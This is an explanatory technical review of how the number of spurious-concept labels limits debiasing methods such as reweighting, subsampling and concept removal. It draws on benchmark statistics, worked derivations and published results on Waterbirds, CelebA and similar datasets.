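# How many spurious-concept labels a debiasing method needs

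## Spurious concepts, concept labels and where debiasing methods use them

A classifier is a program that learns to sort inputs, such as photographs or online comments, into classes from examples labeled with the right class. A neural network trained this way often relies on a feature that correlates with the right class in the training examples but is irrelevant to the task. For example, most photographs of cows show grass, so a network can score well by detecting grass, but it will then misclassify a cow on a beach. The grass is a *spurious concept*, and its link with the class is a *spurious correlation*.

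Debiasing methods try to reduce this reliance. Most of them need examples on which an annotator has labeled the spurious concept as well as the answer. These extra labels are called *concept labels*, and *Just Train Twice* (2021) warns that collecting them for a whole training set can be extremely expensive. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023) adds that practitioners often do not know the relevant concepts in advance, and that privacy or fairness concerns can hinder annotation. It therefore matters in practice how much accuracy falls with fewer labels, which depends a good deal on what the labels are used for.

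### Waterbirds and the other benchmarks

The standard example is Waterbirds, an image dataset introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Each image shows a bird cut from a photo in one collection and pasted onto a background from another. The *task label*, the answer the classifier should give, is waterbird or landbird. The spurious concept is the background, and the concept label records whether it is water or land. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land.

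A *group* is one combination of task label and concept value, so the two kinds of bird and two backgrounds in Waterbirds make four groups. A *group label* identifies an image's group. Every training image already has a task label, so a group label requires exactly one concept label. A *minority group* breaks the correlation and is rare in training. Waterbirds has two minority groups, with 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land out of 4,795 training images.

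*Ordinary training*, known in the literature as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all examples with no correction for groups. Fifty-six images out of 4,795 have little effect on that average. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network this way, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on its worst group. It had classified every training image correctly, including the 56, so the problem did not show in the training results.

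That 60.0% is the *worst-group accuracy*. The other common measure is *out-of-distribution accuracy*, the accuracy on test data where the spurious correlation is absent or changed, such as a test set where half of each kind of bird is shown over water. The two can differ a lot. If four equally large groups have accuracies of 95, 95, 95 and 60%, the out-of-distribution accuracy is 86% and the worst-group accuracy is 60%.

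CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, has the same structure on a larger scale. The task is to tell blond from non-blond hair, the spurious concept is the sex of the person, and the rare group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. LaBonte and colleagues list the size of every group:

| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,225 |
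| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,225 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| CelebA | non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| CelebA | blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| CelebA | blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land among its 1,199 images, whereas the training proportions would give about 14. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds within each class in the validation and test sets because they wanted stable settings for comparing methods, and they warned that tuning on a skewed validation set would probably be harder and noisier. Because of this balancing, they reweighted the groups to their training proportions when they computed the 97.3% average. The CelebA validation set keeps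 the skew of the training data.

The other two datasets in the usual set of four contain text. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the second contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The spurious concept is a negation word (*nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*) in the second sentence, which makes contradiction more likely. The smallest group, pairs where the second sentence follows from the first despite a negation, has 1,521 of 206,175 training examples. CivilComments contains online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, and the spurious concept is the mention of a demographic identity.

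Results reported on the same dataset are not always comparable, because studies use different versions of it. CivilComments has two. *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection it belongs to, records eight identities that can overlap and scores a model by its lowest true positive or true negative rate over them. Many debiasing studies merge the eight into a single yes-or-no concept, which gives four groups, the smallest with 12,731 of about 269,000 training comments. Because the versions differ, LaBonte and colleagues leave results on the eight-identity version out of their comparison. Some researchers also modify MultiNLI by adding exclamation marks to sentences and using those as the spurious concept.

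Concept labels are not scarce in any of these benchmarks. The backgrounds in Waterbirds were chosen when the dataset was made, and a word search labels all of MultiNLI in seconds. To study scarcity on these benchmarks, researchers hide labels that already exist.

### Two families of method

A classification network turns each input into a vector, the *embedding*, and its last layer is a linear classifier that computes the answer from that vector. *Concept removal* transforms the embeddings so that a linear classifier can no longer recover the spurious concept from them. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure, which freezes the trained network, fits a linear classifier that predicts the concept from the embedding, projects out the directions that classifier uses, and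 fits a new last layer for the task. If the columns of a matrix V are perpendicular unit vectors that span the concept's directions, the projection replaces each embedding z with (I − VVᵀ)z. Finding V requires the concept labels. Because background and bird occur together, the concept classifier may pick up features of the bird, and the projection then deletes those as well.

*Reweighting* changes how much each group counts in training, without deleting anything from the embedding. Group-weighted training gives all groups equal total weight, either by scaling their losses or by drawing examples from rare groups more often. Subsampling discards random examples from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst-off group, in practice by shifting weight towards groups with high loss during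 training.

All three need a group label for every training example. With these labels, the gains can be large. In a tuned comparison by Sagawa and colleagues, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ordinary training, 88.0% for group-weighted training and 91.4% for Group DRO. On CelebA, the figures were 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. On MultiNLI, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%, but group-weighted training lowered it slightly, to 64.8%.

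Subsampling works surprisingly well, even though on Waterbirds it keeps only 4 × 56 = 224 images and discards the other 4,571. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, averaged worst-group accuracy over the four benchmarks and got 78.8% for subsampling, 80.5% for Group DRO and 73.5% for ordinary training. The size of modern networks may be part of the explanation. Weights should have little effect on a network that can fit every training example, whereas deleting examples changes the data it fits. Consistent with this, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) found that enlarging networks that can fit every training example raised worst-group error under reweighting and lowered it under subsampling.

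Reweighting can also be applied after a network is trained. *Last-layer retraining* refits only the final linear layer, using held-out examples called the *retraining set*, and keeps the other layers fixed. Deep Feature Reweighting, which balances the groups in that set, is the best-known version. Some methods in both families replace missing annotations with *pseudo-labels*, concept or group labels that a model estimates.

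### Three uses of a concept label

Researchers use concept labels to fit the correction, choose its settings and measure the result. For fitting, concept removal uses them to estimate V, and reweighting uses them to set the group weights. Their use in choosing settings is easier to overlook. Every method has a learning rate, a regularisation strength and a stopping point, and researchers usually try many combinations and keep the one with the best worst-group accuracy on a set of validation examples, the *selection set*. Computing worst-group accuracy requires group labels, both on the selection set and on the test set.

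When a paper reports that a method uses "no group labels", it often means that the method doesn't use them to fit the model, though it may still use them for model selection. *Just Train Twice*, whose method gives extra weight to the examples that a first model gets wrong, assumes that group labels are missing from the training data but may exist on a much smaller validation set. LaBonte and colleagues state the exception in their abstract: "no group annotations (other than for model selection)". Selection can still involve many labels, as the CelebA validation set has 19,867 images with group labels. The Waterbirds validation set has more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set, so a method that uses labels only for selection can draw on more examples of this rarest group than one that trains on every labelled training image.

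Idrissi and colleagues measured how much selection labels help. They compared seven methods, first choosing settings by worst-group validation accuracy and then by average validation accuracy, which needs no concept labels. The switch lowered worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four benchmarks, by 10.4 to 24.4 points depending on the method. Labels for fitting helped less. The best method without them reached 76.2%, compared with 80.5% for Group DRO, which uses them. Both figures assume a fully labelled selection set. The experiment compared only a full set with none, so it doesn't show how many selection labels would have been enough.

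Even the baseline, ordinary training, uses group labels to select a model, and these labels help only if the search includes a good one. Idrissi and colleagues tried fifty combinations of settings on Waterbirds, used group labels to pick the best, and reached 85.5% accuracy on the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues also picked their model with group labels, but from a narrower search, and reached 63.7%.

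The same labels can also serve either training or model selection. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022) considers a setting where group labels exist only on the validation split, and researchers can use them for either purpose. LaBonte and colleagues split the validation set in half, using one half for retraining and the other for selection. A fair comparison therefore has to count the whole *label budget*, which is the number of examples for which a method requires concept labels for any purpose.

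Label counts rarely include the labels used for measurement, but their number limits how well the other two uses can be evaluated. CelebA's test set has 180 images of blond men. If a classifier's true accuracy on blond men is 85%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 2.7 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between two trained models may be chance.

### What a number of labels hides

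Suppose an annotator labels the background of 500 Waterbirds training images drawn at random. The expected number of waterbirds on land is 500 × 56 / 4,795, or about six. The rest are roughly 365 landbirds on land, 110 waterbirds on water and 19 landbirds on water. Subsampling every group to the size of the smallest would keep about 24 images. About 6% of such draws contain two or fewer waterbirds on land. On CelebA, 500 random labels would include about four blond men.

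The number of labeled waterbirds on land depends on how the annotator picks images. Because task labels are already known, the annotator could use all 500 concept labels on the 1,113 waterbirds and expect to find about 25 on land. Two experiments that each use 500 concept labels can therefore differ fourfold in how many of these most important examples they include.

Scarcity also comes in different forms, which studies often mix even though they pose different problems. For example, a dataset could have six labelled waterbirds on land because only 500 of its 4,795 images are labelled, because it has only 500 images in total, or because all 4,795 are labelled but the group's share is a tenth of what it is now.

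With *fewer labels on the same data*, the network can still learn from every image and its task label. Holstege and colleagues tested this setting with 1,500, 1,000 and 500 concept labels, keeping the spurious correlation as strong in the labelled subset as in the full dataset. The three reweighting methods in their comparison could fit the last layer only on the labelled images. Concept removal used the labelled images to find the concept's directions, projected those directions out of all the embeddings, and then fitted the task classifier on the full dataset. A difference between the two families in such a test therefore partly reflects that concept removal also uses the images without concept labels.

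*Less data altogether* means fewer task labels as well as fewer concept labels. The network then has fewer images from which to learn what a waterbird looks like, so its embedding may be poor before any correction begins, and annotating the existing images further cannot fix this.

*A smaller minority share at a fixed total* strengthens the spurious correlation without changing the number of images or labels. Relying on the background then helps the network more, and concept removal has fewer examples in which the bird and background don't match. LaBonte and colleagues isolated this change by varying the percentage of worst-group examples in the retraining set while holding its size constant.

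Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, combined a small dataset with a tiny minority share to imitate medical applications. Most of their tests used 1,000 images, 800 for training and 200 for validation, with 1% in each minority group. That left eight training and two validation examples per minority group. In one condition, they gave the label-dependent methods true labels for all these images. Selection was still close to guesswork, because a group's accuracy measured on two validation examples can only be 0, 50 or 100%.

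## Theory: how few labels limit reweighting

The case for reweighting rests on importance weighting, a statistical technique for estimating an average over one population from a sample of another. When groups occur in different proportions in the training and test data, importance weighting multiplies each training example's loss by the *likelihood ratio*, its group's share of the test data divided by its group's share of the training data. The expected weighted loss on the training data then equals the expected loss on the test data, as long as every test group also occurs in training. With unlimited data, the average loss equals its expectation, so the model that minimises the weighted training loss also minimises the expected test loss.

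If each of the four Waterbirds groups counts for a quarter of the test, the ratio is 0.25 / 0.0117, or about 21, for a waterbird on land and 0.25 / 0.73, or 0.34, for a landbird on land. One waterbird on land therefore counts as much as 62 landbirds on land.

Reweighting relies on 56 images to represent all waterbirds on land. If a few of them are blurred or oddly posed, the model fits those oddities with 21 times the usual weight. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) makes the general point that a very small minority sample may not reflect the distribution it came from. With fewer labels, there may be no images from this group to reweight. About 31% of random draws of 100 Waterbirds training images contain no waterbird on land.

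### The best weight for a small sample

*Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2024), by the team that tested concept removal with 500 to 1,500 labels, studies how far the best weights depart from the likelihood ratios. It solves the problem for a linear regression with two groups. Each example has d independent, normally distributed features with variance 1. Its target is an intercept plus a linear function of the features plus noise of variance σ². The linear function is the same for both groups, but the intercept is a₁ in the minority group and a₀ in the majority group. The minority group makes up a share pₜᵣ of the n training examples and pₜₑ of the test data. The fitted model doesn't see the group, so it must use one intercept for both.

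Let p be the share of the total weight that goes to the minority group. Each minority example then has weight p/pₜᵣ, and each majority example has weight (1 − p)/(1 − pₜᵣ). Setting p = pₜᵣ gives ordinary training, and setting p = pₜₑ gives likelihood-ratio weighting.

On average, the fitted intercept is pa₁ + (1 − p)a₀. It misses the minority intercept by (1 − p)(a₁ − a₀) and the majority intercept by p(a₁ − a₀). Squaring these errors and averaging them over the test data gives the bias term:

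bias² = [pₜₑ(1 − p)² + (1 − pₜₑ)p²] (a₁ − a₀)²

This is smallest at p = pₜₑ, as the likelihood-ratio argument implies. But the d + 1 fitted coefficients also vary from one training sample to the next, which adds a variance term:

variance = σ² [p²/pₜᵣ + (1 − p)²/(1 − pₜᵣ)] (d + 1)/n

The variance is smallest at p = pₜᵣ, where all weights are equal. To find the best compromise, take the derivative of the sum with respect to p, set it to zero and divide by 2(a₁ − a₀)². This gives (p − pₜₑ) + η(p − pₜᵣ) = 0, and therefore

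p* = (pₜₑ + ηpₜᵣ)/(1 + η), where η = σ²(d + 1) / [n(a₁ − a₀)²pₜᵣ(1 − pₜᵣ)]

The best share p* is a weighted average of the test share and the training share, and a larger η moves it closer to the training share. Noise and extra features increase η, while more data and a larger gap between the groups reduce it. When the minority is rare, η depends on the sample size almost entirely through npₜᵣ, the number of minority examples.

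For example, let σ² = 1, a₁ − a₀ = 1, d = 9, pₜᵣ = 0.1 and pₜₑ = 0.5. Then η is 0.11 for n = 1,000 and 1.11 for n = 100. The table compares three choices of p and omits the noise σ², which no model can avoid.

| n | Weights | p | Bias² | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | none | 0.10 | 0.410 | 0.010 | 0.420 |
| 1,000 | best | 0.46 | 0.252 | 0.024 | 0.276 |
| 1,000 | likelihood ratio | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.028 | 0.278 |
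| 100 | none | 0.10 | 0.410 | 0.100 | 0.510 |
| 100 | best | 0.29 | 0.294 | 0.140 | 0.434 |
| 100 | likelihood ratio | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.278 | 0.528 |

With 1,000 examples, weighting by the likelihood ratio is nearly optimal. With 100 examples, ten of them from the minority, it is slightly worse than no weighting. The two perform equally well at η = 1, which here means about 11 minority examples.

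The formula is a large-n approximation, because the derivation replaces the measured covariance of the features with its limit. Ten minority examples and ten coefficients are far from that limit, so 0.29 is more a guide to which way to adjust the setting than a precise value for it.

The result also depends on the choice to minimise average test loss, which can fall even as the minority group's loss rises. At n = 100, moving p from 0.50 to 0.29 raises the minority group's expected loss from 0.53 to 0.65, again excluding noise. If the aim were to minimise the worst group's loss, p = 0.50 would remain the best choice even with 100 examples.

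### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* expresses the cost of unequal weights as a number of examples. It is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average with the same variance:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the example with n = 100 and p = 0.5, ten minority examples have weight 5 and ninety majority examples have weight 0.56. The weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to 278, with 250 of that from the minority examples, so the effective sample size is 100² / 278 = 36. The variance term above equals σ²(d + 1) divided by this effective sample size.

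When k groups get equal total weight, the effective sample size is k² divided by the sum of 1/n_g over the groups, where n_g is the size of group g. The smallest group dominates that sum. Waterbirds has four groups, the smallest with 56 examples, so its effective sample size would stay below 16 × 56 = 896 even with millions more landbirds. The next table applies the formula to the benchmark group sizes and to the group sizes expected among 500 random labels.

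| Labelled data | Examples | Effective sample size with equal group weights | Examples left after subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, all | 4,795 | 652 | 224 |
| Waterbirds, 500 random labels | 500 | about 69 | about 24 |
| CelebA, all | 162,770 | about 20,200 | 5,548 |
| CelebA, 500 random labels | 500 | about 58 | about 16 |

### Weighting compared with subsampling

By this measure weighting is never worse than subsampling, and with four groups it can be up to four times better. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, reached a similar conclusion for last-layer retraining. They studied two classes of unequal size instead of four groups, with normally distributed embeddings whose dimension d is smaller than the number of retraining examples. In their formula for worst-class error, the damage from limited data depends only on d divided by a sample size.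 For the best weights, this is the effective sample size under equal class weights, and for subsampling it is the number of examples left. With a minority share of 20%, five retraining examples per dimension and class means four standard deviations apart, the formula gives a worst-class error of 5.5% for weighting and 9.1% for subsampling.

Stromberg and colleagues find that the best weight is larger than the likelihood ratio, whereas Holstege and colleagues found that it should be smaller. In the same example, the majority class is four times as large as the minority, but the best minority weight is 7. The two results have different targets. Stromberg and colleagues minimise the error of the worst class, and a linear classifier fitted to limited data leans further towards the majority than the class sizes alone would suggest, so the weight has to correct for that as well. The regression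 formula is therefore not a reason to shrink the weights when the goal is worst-group accuracy.

Stromberg and colleagues show that reweighting can equalise the error rates of the two classes only if there are more than d/2 minority examples. Below that, the minority class has the higher error at every weight. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) gives a comparable threshold for a correction that moves the decision boundary away from the minority class. When the classes are highly imbalanced but moderately easy to separate, this correction reduces the minority error from nearly 100% to nearly zero. When they are highly imbalanced and hard to separate, the average of the two error rates is no better than chance (50%), whatever the size of the correction.

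### Why weights stop working when a network fits everything

These results favour weighting, yet subsampling does well in practice, partly because large networks can fit every training example. With the usual logistic loss, training continues after all examples are on the correct side of the boundary, because the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident. If a linear classifier can separate the data, training converges to the *maximum-margin classifier*, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. Multiplying an example's loss by 21 doesn't move the example, so the boundary ends up in the same place.

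Byrd and Lipton observed this fading effect in deep networks in 2019, and Xu, Ye and Ruan gave a formal account of it in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021). *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that the demonstrations all used losses that shrink exponentially as confidence grows, such as the logistic loss.

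Weights still change how quickly a network learns each class. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but needed until step 183 to tell the two rare ones apart. With weights, it improved on all four at a similar pace and could tell them apart by step 70. Their simplified mathematical model shows the same pattern, and in that model, weighted and unweighted training converge to the same solution if they run long enough.

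Long training can therefore undo the benefit. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) balanced the classes without using group labels and trained until the loss was close to zero. When they upweighted the smaller class or sampled it more often, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during training to a level no better than without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting on the minority group within the smaller class.

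Stopping training early or adding regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients, keeps the weights effective. The penalty prevents the model from becoming ever more confident, so it has to trade errors on some examples against errors on others, and the weights determine how much each error counts. Choosing the stopping point or the penalty strength usually requires more group labels in the selection set.

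Last-layer retraining fits few parameters, but it avoids the problem only if labels are plentiful. The embedding of a ResNet-50, the image network in many of these studies, has 2,048 dimensions, and a linear classifier can separate 500 points in that space almost regardless of their labels. So with 500 labels, an unregularised last layer will fit all of them, and reweighting will have little effect.

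### The theoretical case for discarding data

Subsampling still works in this situation. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, traced the benefit to the most extreme examples in each group, which determine the maximum-margin boundary. The extremes of a larger sample tend to lie further from its mean. The largest of 3,498 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean, while the largest of 56 draws is only about 2.3 above it. If two classes have these sizes, the boundary halfway between their extremes is on average about 0.6 standard deviations too close to the minority class. Cutting the majority class to 56 examples moves the boundary back to the middle on average.

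When the classes are balanced but the groups within them are not, the boundary tilts instead of shifting. Chaudhuri and colleagues modelled an embedding with one feature for the task label and one for the spurious concept. If the large groups extend far enough beyond the small ones, ordinary training converges to the classifier it would have learned without the minority groups, and subsampling has a lower worst-group error with high probability. This depends on the shape of the distribution. If values are spread evenly over a fixed range, there are no tails, so a larger sample extends barely further than a small one and discarding data does not help.

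Their check on real data loosely supports the explanation. They reduced the ResNet-50 embedding to its four main directions of variation and plotted the groups along them, and the distributions did have tails. In this four-dimensional version, subsampling raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA. But both the theorems and this experiment compare subsampling with ordinary training, so they don't show that subsampling beats weighting with good regularisation.

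A second argument for subsampling rests on a limit that applies to every algorithm. *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification* (Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto, 2022) studies *excess risk*, the error above that of the best possible classifier, on a test with equal numbers from a majority and a minority. When the minority is a rare class with nₘᵢₙ training examples, every algorithm has an excess risk of at least 1/(600 nₘᵢₙ^(1/3)) on its least favourable problem, however many majority examples there are. A simple classifier trained on subsampled data achieves the same rate, up to a constant. At this rate, halving the excess risk takes eight times as many minority examples.

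Majority data can help if the two groups are similar. For groups with the same relation between input and answer, Chatterji and colleagues define an overlap τ, from 0 for groups with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. Extra majority examples help once τ is well above nₘᵢₙ/nₘₐⱼ, the ratio of the group sizes. This may be why subsampling does badly on MultiNLI, where its worst-group accuracy is 68.9%, compared with 78.0% for the best method in their table. A network can probably learn a lot about sentence pairs with a negation from pairs without one.

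Chatterji and colleagues also tested the prediction on photographs of 2,500 cats and 500 dogs, using weighted training with early stopping. Adding only dogs raised accuracy by about 6 points, while adding only cats had little effect and sometimes lowered it. This suggests using the available labels to find minority examples. However, equal counts don't guarantee equal accuracy. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows that in regression, estimation error can affect two groups of the same size differently if their features have different distributions.

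### Learning the weights on held-out data

The formula for p* requires the noise level and the gap between the groups, which nobody knows for a real dataset. Holstege and colleagues therefore estimate the group weights from the data, together with the last layer:

1. Split the group-labelled examples into a training part and a validation part, and start with the likelihood-ratio weights.
2. Fit the last layer on the training part with the current weights.
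3. Compute the loss on the validation part, weighted by likelihood ratios so that it estimates the test loss.
4. Calculate how that loss would change if each group's weight changed slightly. The implicit function theorem gives the answer without a separate refit for every group.
5. Raise the weights that would lower the loss, reduce the others, rescale them to sum to one, and return to step 2.

After 100 or 200 rounds, the procedure keeps the weights with the lowest validation loss. The likelihood ratios in step 3 are as noisy as before, but with four groups the noise affects the choice of only three free numbers rather than thousands of coefficients. A variant for group DRO minimises the worst group's loss in step 3.

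With all labels available, learned weights raised the worst-group accuracy of group-weighted retraining from 82.6% to 85.4% on Waterbirds and from 85.7% to 87.0% on CelebA. But when the procedure learned what fraction of each group to keep for subsampling on CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell from 87.6% to 83.3%, while the average accuracy over groups, which the procedure was optimising, hardly changed.

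The validation set also needs labels, and it can be too small. Holstege and colleagues replaced the balanced Waterbirds validation set with one in the training proportions, so about 14 waterbirds on land carry a quarter of the weight in the validation loss. When they used smaller subsets of CelebA, the benefit of learned weights was largest at about a tenth of the data and fell at a twentieth, probably because the validation set had become too small.

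### From error rates to label counts

None of these results gives the number of labels a real network needs. The bound of Chatterji and colleagues is too loose for that. With 56 minority examples, it guarantees only that the excess risk on the least favourable problem is at least 0.04 percentage points.

Newer sample-size results have the opposite problem, because they require far more examples than debiasing methods need in practice. Okoroafor (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle*, studied how many examples a learner needs to come close to the best available classifier on every group at once. The number grows as (d_G + d_H)/ε², where d_G and d_H measure the complexity of the set of groups and the set of classifiers, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The tolerance ε applies to a group's excess error multiplied by the group's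 share of the data. Waterbirds on land are 1.17% of the training images, so an excess error of 10 points on them corresponds to ε = 0.00117. If some classifier is perfect on each group, the requirement for a short list of groups grows only as 1/ε, but a last layer with 2,049 coefficients would still need roughly 1.8 million examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Debiasing methods work on Waterbirds with 4,795 training images.

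Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, studied the use of data from several environments, such as different hospitals, instead of group labels. The number of examples needed per environment is proportional to k(d − k)/(mγ²), where d is the number of features, k the number of dimensions that predict the answer reliably in every environment, m the number of environments, and γ the amount by which the spurious features differ between environments. Halving γ quadruples the number of examples needed, and at γ = 0 even unlimited data may not be enough. The constant of proportionality is unknown, so the formula can be used to compare two datasets' requirements but not to calculate how many examples either one needs.

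Stromberg and colleagues' condition, more than d/2 minority examples, comes closest to a usable count, but it is unclear what to use for d. A ResNet-50 embedding has 2,048 dimensions, which would require 1,025 minority examples. But Chaudhuri and colleagues found that four directions contain about 99% of the embedding's variance, and with d = 4, three examples would be enough. Stromberg and colleagues use a similar variance-based value of d in their experiments and call it heuristic. It predicted the best weight well on one image dataset and only roughly on CelebA.

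## Theory and simulation: how few labels limit concept removal

Concept removal uses labels only to estimate which directions in the embedding carry the spurious concept, so it should depend on labels less than reweighting does. However, the estimated directions can be wrong for two reasons, and adding labels reliably fixes only one of them.

### How the methods find the directions

In the simplest case, the matrix V in the projection (I − VVᵀ)z has a single column v. A logistic regression predicts the concept from the embedding, and dividing its coefficients by their length gives v.

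Projecting out one classifier's direction often leaves another direction that still predicts the concept. *Iterative null-space projection* (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues proposed in 2020, therefore repeats the fit and the projection until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common concept value. *Relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure* (RLACE), from 2022, trains the projection and a concept classifier against each other until the classifier can no longer predict the concept.

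*Least-squares concept erasure* (LEACE), which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces this training with a formula. It uses the fact that no linear classifier can predict a concept better than a constant guess exactly when every coordinate of the embedding has zero covariance with the concept. Let c be the vector of these covariances before removal and Σ the covariance matrix of the embedding. For a yes-or-no concept and embeddings with mean zero, LEACE replaces z by

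z − c (cᵀΣ⁻¹z) / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

This map changes the embeddings least, in mean squared distance, of all linear maps that bring the covariance to zero. Only c requires concept labels, since Σ can be computed from all images. For a yes-or-no concept, c is proportional to the difference between the mean embedding of images with the concept and the mean embedding of those without it, so LEACE uses concept labels only to estimate these two means.

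### Sampling noise and entanglement

The first error is *sampling noise*. An average over few images is imprecise, and the errors add up across the embedding's many coordinates. Suppose the embedding has d independent features with variance 1 for each concept value, the two means are 2 apart, and half of the n labelled images have each value. The squared noise in the estimated difference between the means is then about 4d/n, while the true squared difference is 4. The table shows how far the estimated direction is from the true one, and how much of the gap between the means remains in new images after the estimated direction is projected out.

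| Dimensions | Concept labels | Angle to the true direction | Gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 11° | 20% |
| 300 | 500 | 38° | 61% |
| 300 | 5,000 | 14° | 24% |
| 2,048 | 500 | 64° | 90% |

LEACE makes the covariance exactly zero only in the data used to compute c, so this gap can remain in other data. Real embeddings concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so the table overstates the gap. Reducing the embedding to its main directions of variation before removing the concept also helps, and needs no concept labels.

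The second error is *entanglement*, which is when removing the concept also removes task information. In the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the images with a water background show waterbirds, compared with 1.6% of those with a land background. If bird and background each add a fixed vector to the embedding, the difference between the water and land means equals the background vector plus 0.84 times the bird vector. With more labels, we could estimate this difference more precisely, but it would still include the bird vector.

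Comparing backgrounds separately for waterbirds and landbirds would cancel the bird vector, but the comparison would depend on the 56 waterbirds on land and the 184 landbirds on water. The same shortage of minority examples limits reweighting.

### Why a concept classifier uses task features

INLP uses a classifier instead of a difference of means. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) showed in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that such a classifier can use task features even when the concept and the task occupy separate coordinates and the concept coordinates alone predict every concept label correctly. Their proof concerns the maximum-margin classifier, to which logistic regression converges on separable data. If the task features also predict the concept correctly for the examples closest to the boundary, this classifier gives those features some weight because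 that widens the margin.

In a two-dimensional example, the first coordinate represents the background and the second the bird, with positive values for water and waterbirds. Two images have water backgrounds, at (1, 1) and (3, −1), and two have land backgrounds, at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1). The first coordinate alone separates the backgrounds with a margin of 1. The sum of the two coordinates separates them with a margin of 1.41, so the maximum-margin classifier uses the sum. Projecting out that direction moves both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0). A waterbird on water and a landbird on land then have the same embedding, so no last layer can distinguish them.

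A single extra landbird on water at (1, −1) would prevent this, because it lies exactly on the tilted boundary. The maximum-margin classifier would then use only the first coordinate. In this example, more labels help with entanglement only if they include minority images close to the boundary.

Kumar and colleagues also proved that later rounds of INLP cannot undo the damage done by the first. Each further round shortens the embeddings unless it repeats a direction already removed, so enough rounds can erase everything. In experiments on three kinds of text task and one synthetic task, INLP removed more task information as the correlation grew, until the classifier did no better than chance. When they applied INLP to a classifier that did not use the concept, the resulting classifier either used the concept or was less accurate.

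### Using task labels to protect task information

*Joint subspace estimation* (JSE), the method in the 2024 concept-removal paper by Holstege and colleagues, estimates concept and task directions together. It fits two logistic regressions at once, one for the concept and one for the task, and requires their coefficient vectors to be perpendicular. Because the first pair may still be mixed, JSE repeats the fit in two nested loops:

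1. Fit a concept direction and a task direction.
2. If the task direction passes two tests, project it out and return to step 1.
3. Once no further task direction passes, test the current concept direction.
4. If it passes, add it to V, restore the task directions and start again. Otherwise stop.

A concept direction must predict the concept better than a constant guess does, and better than it predicts the task. A task direction must pass the same tests with the roles reversed. INLP applies only the comparison with a constant guess, so it can delete a direction that mainly describes the bird.

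Both tests compare average losses and give each of the four groups equal weight. Otherwise the large groups, where bird and background match, would hide the difference between a bird direction and a background direction. But the variance of the average is then

(1/16) Σ s_g²/n_g

where n_g is the number of examples in group g and s_g² is the variance of the loss difference within it. If that variance is the same in every group, the test is as precise as one on a balanced sample of the effective sample size from the theory of reweighting. For 500 random Waterbirds labels, that is about 69 examples. The tests normally use a separate validation set, so fewer still may be available. If a test misses a real concept direction, JSE stops too early and leaves part of the concept in the embedding.

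The tests also need an adjustment when one label is easier to predict than the other. In a simulation where the concept was easier to predict than the task, JSE without this adjustment lost accuracy at a correlation of 0.9. Holstege and colleagues avoided the loss by shifting the threshold by the difference in how well the first pair of directions predicted their labels on the validation set.

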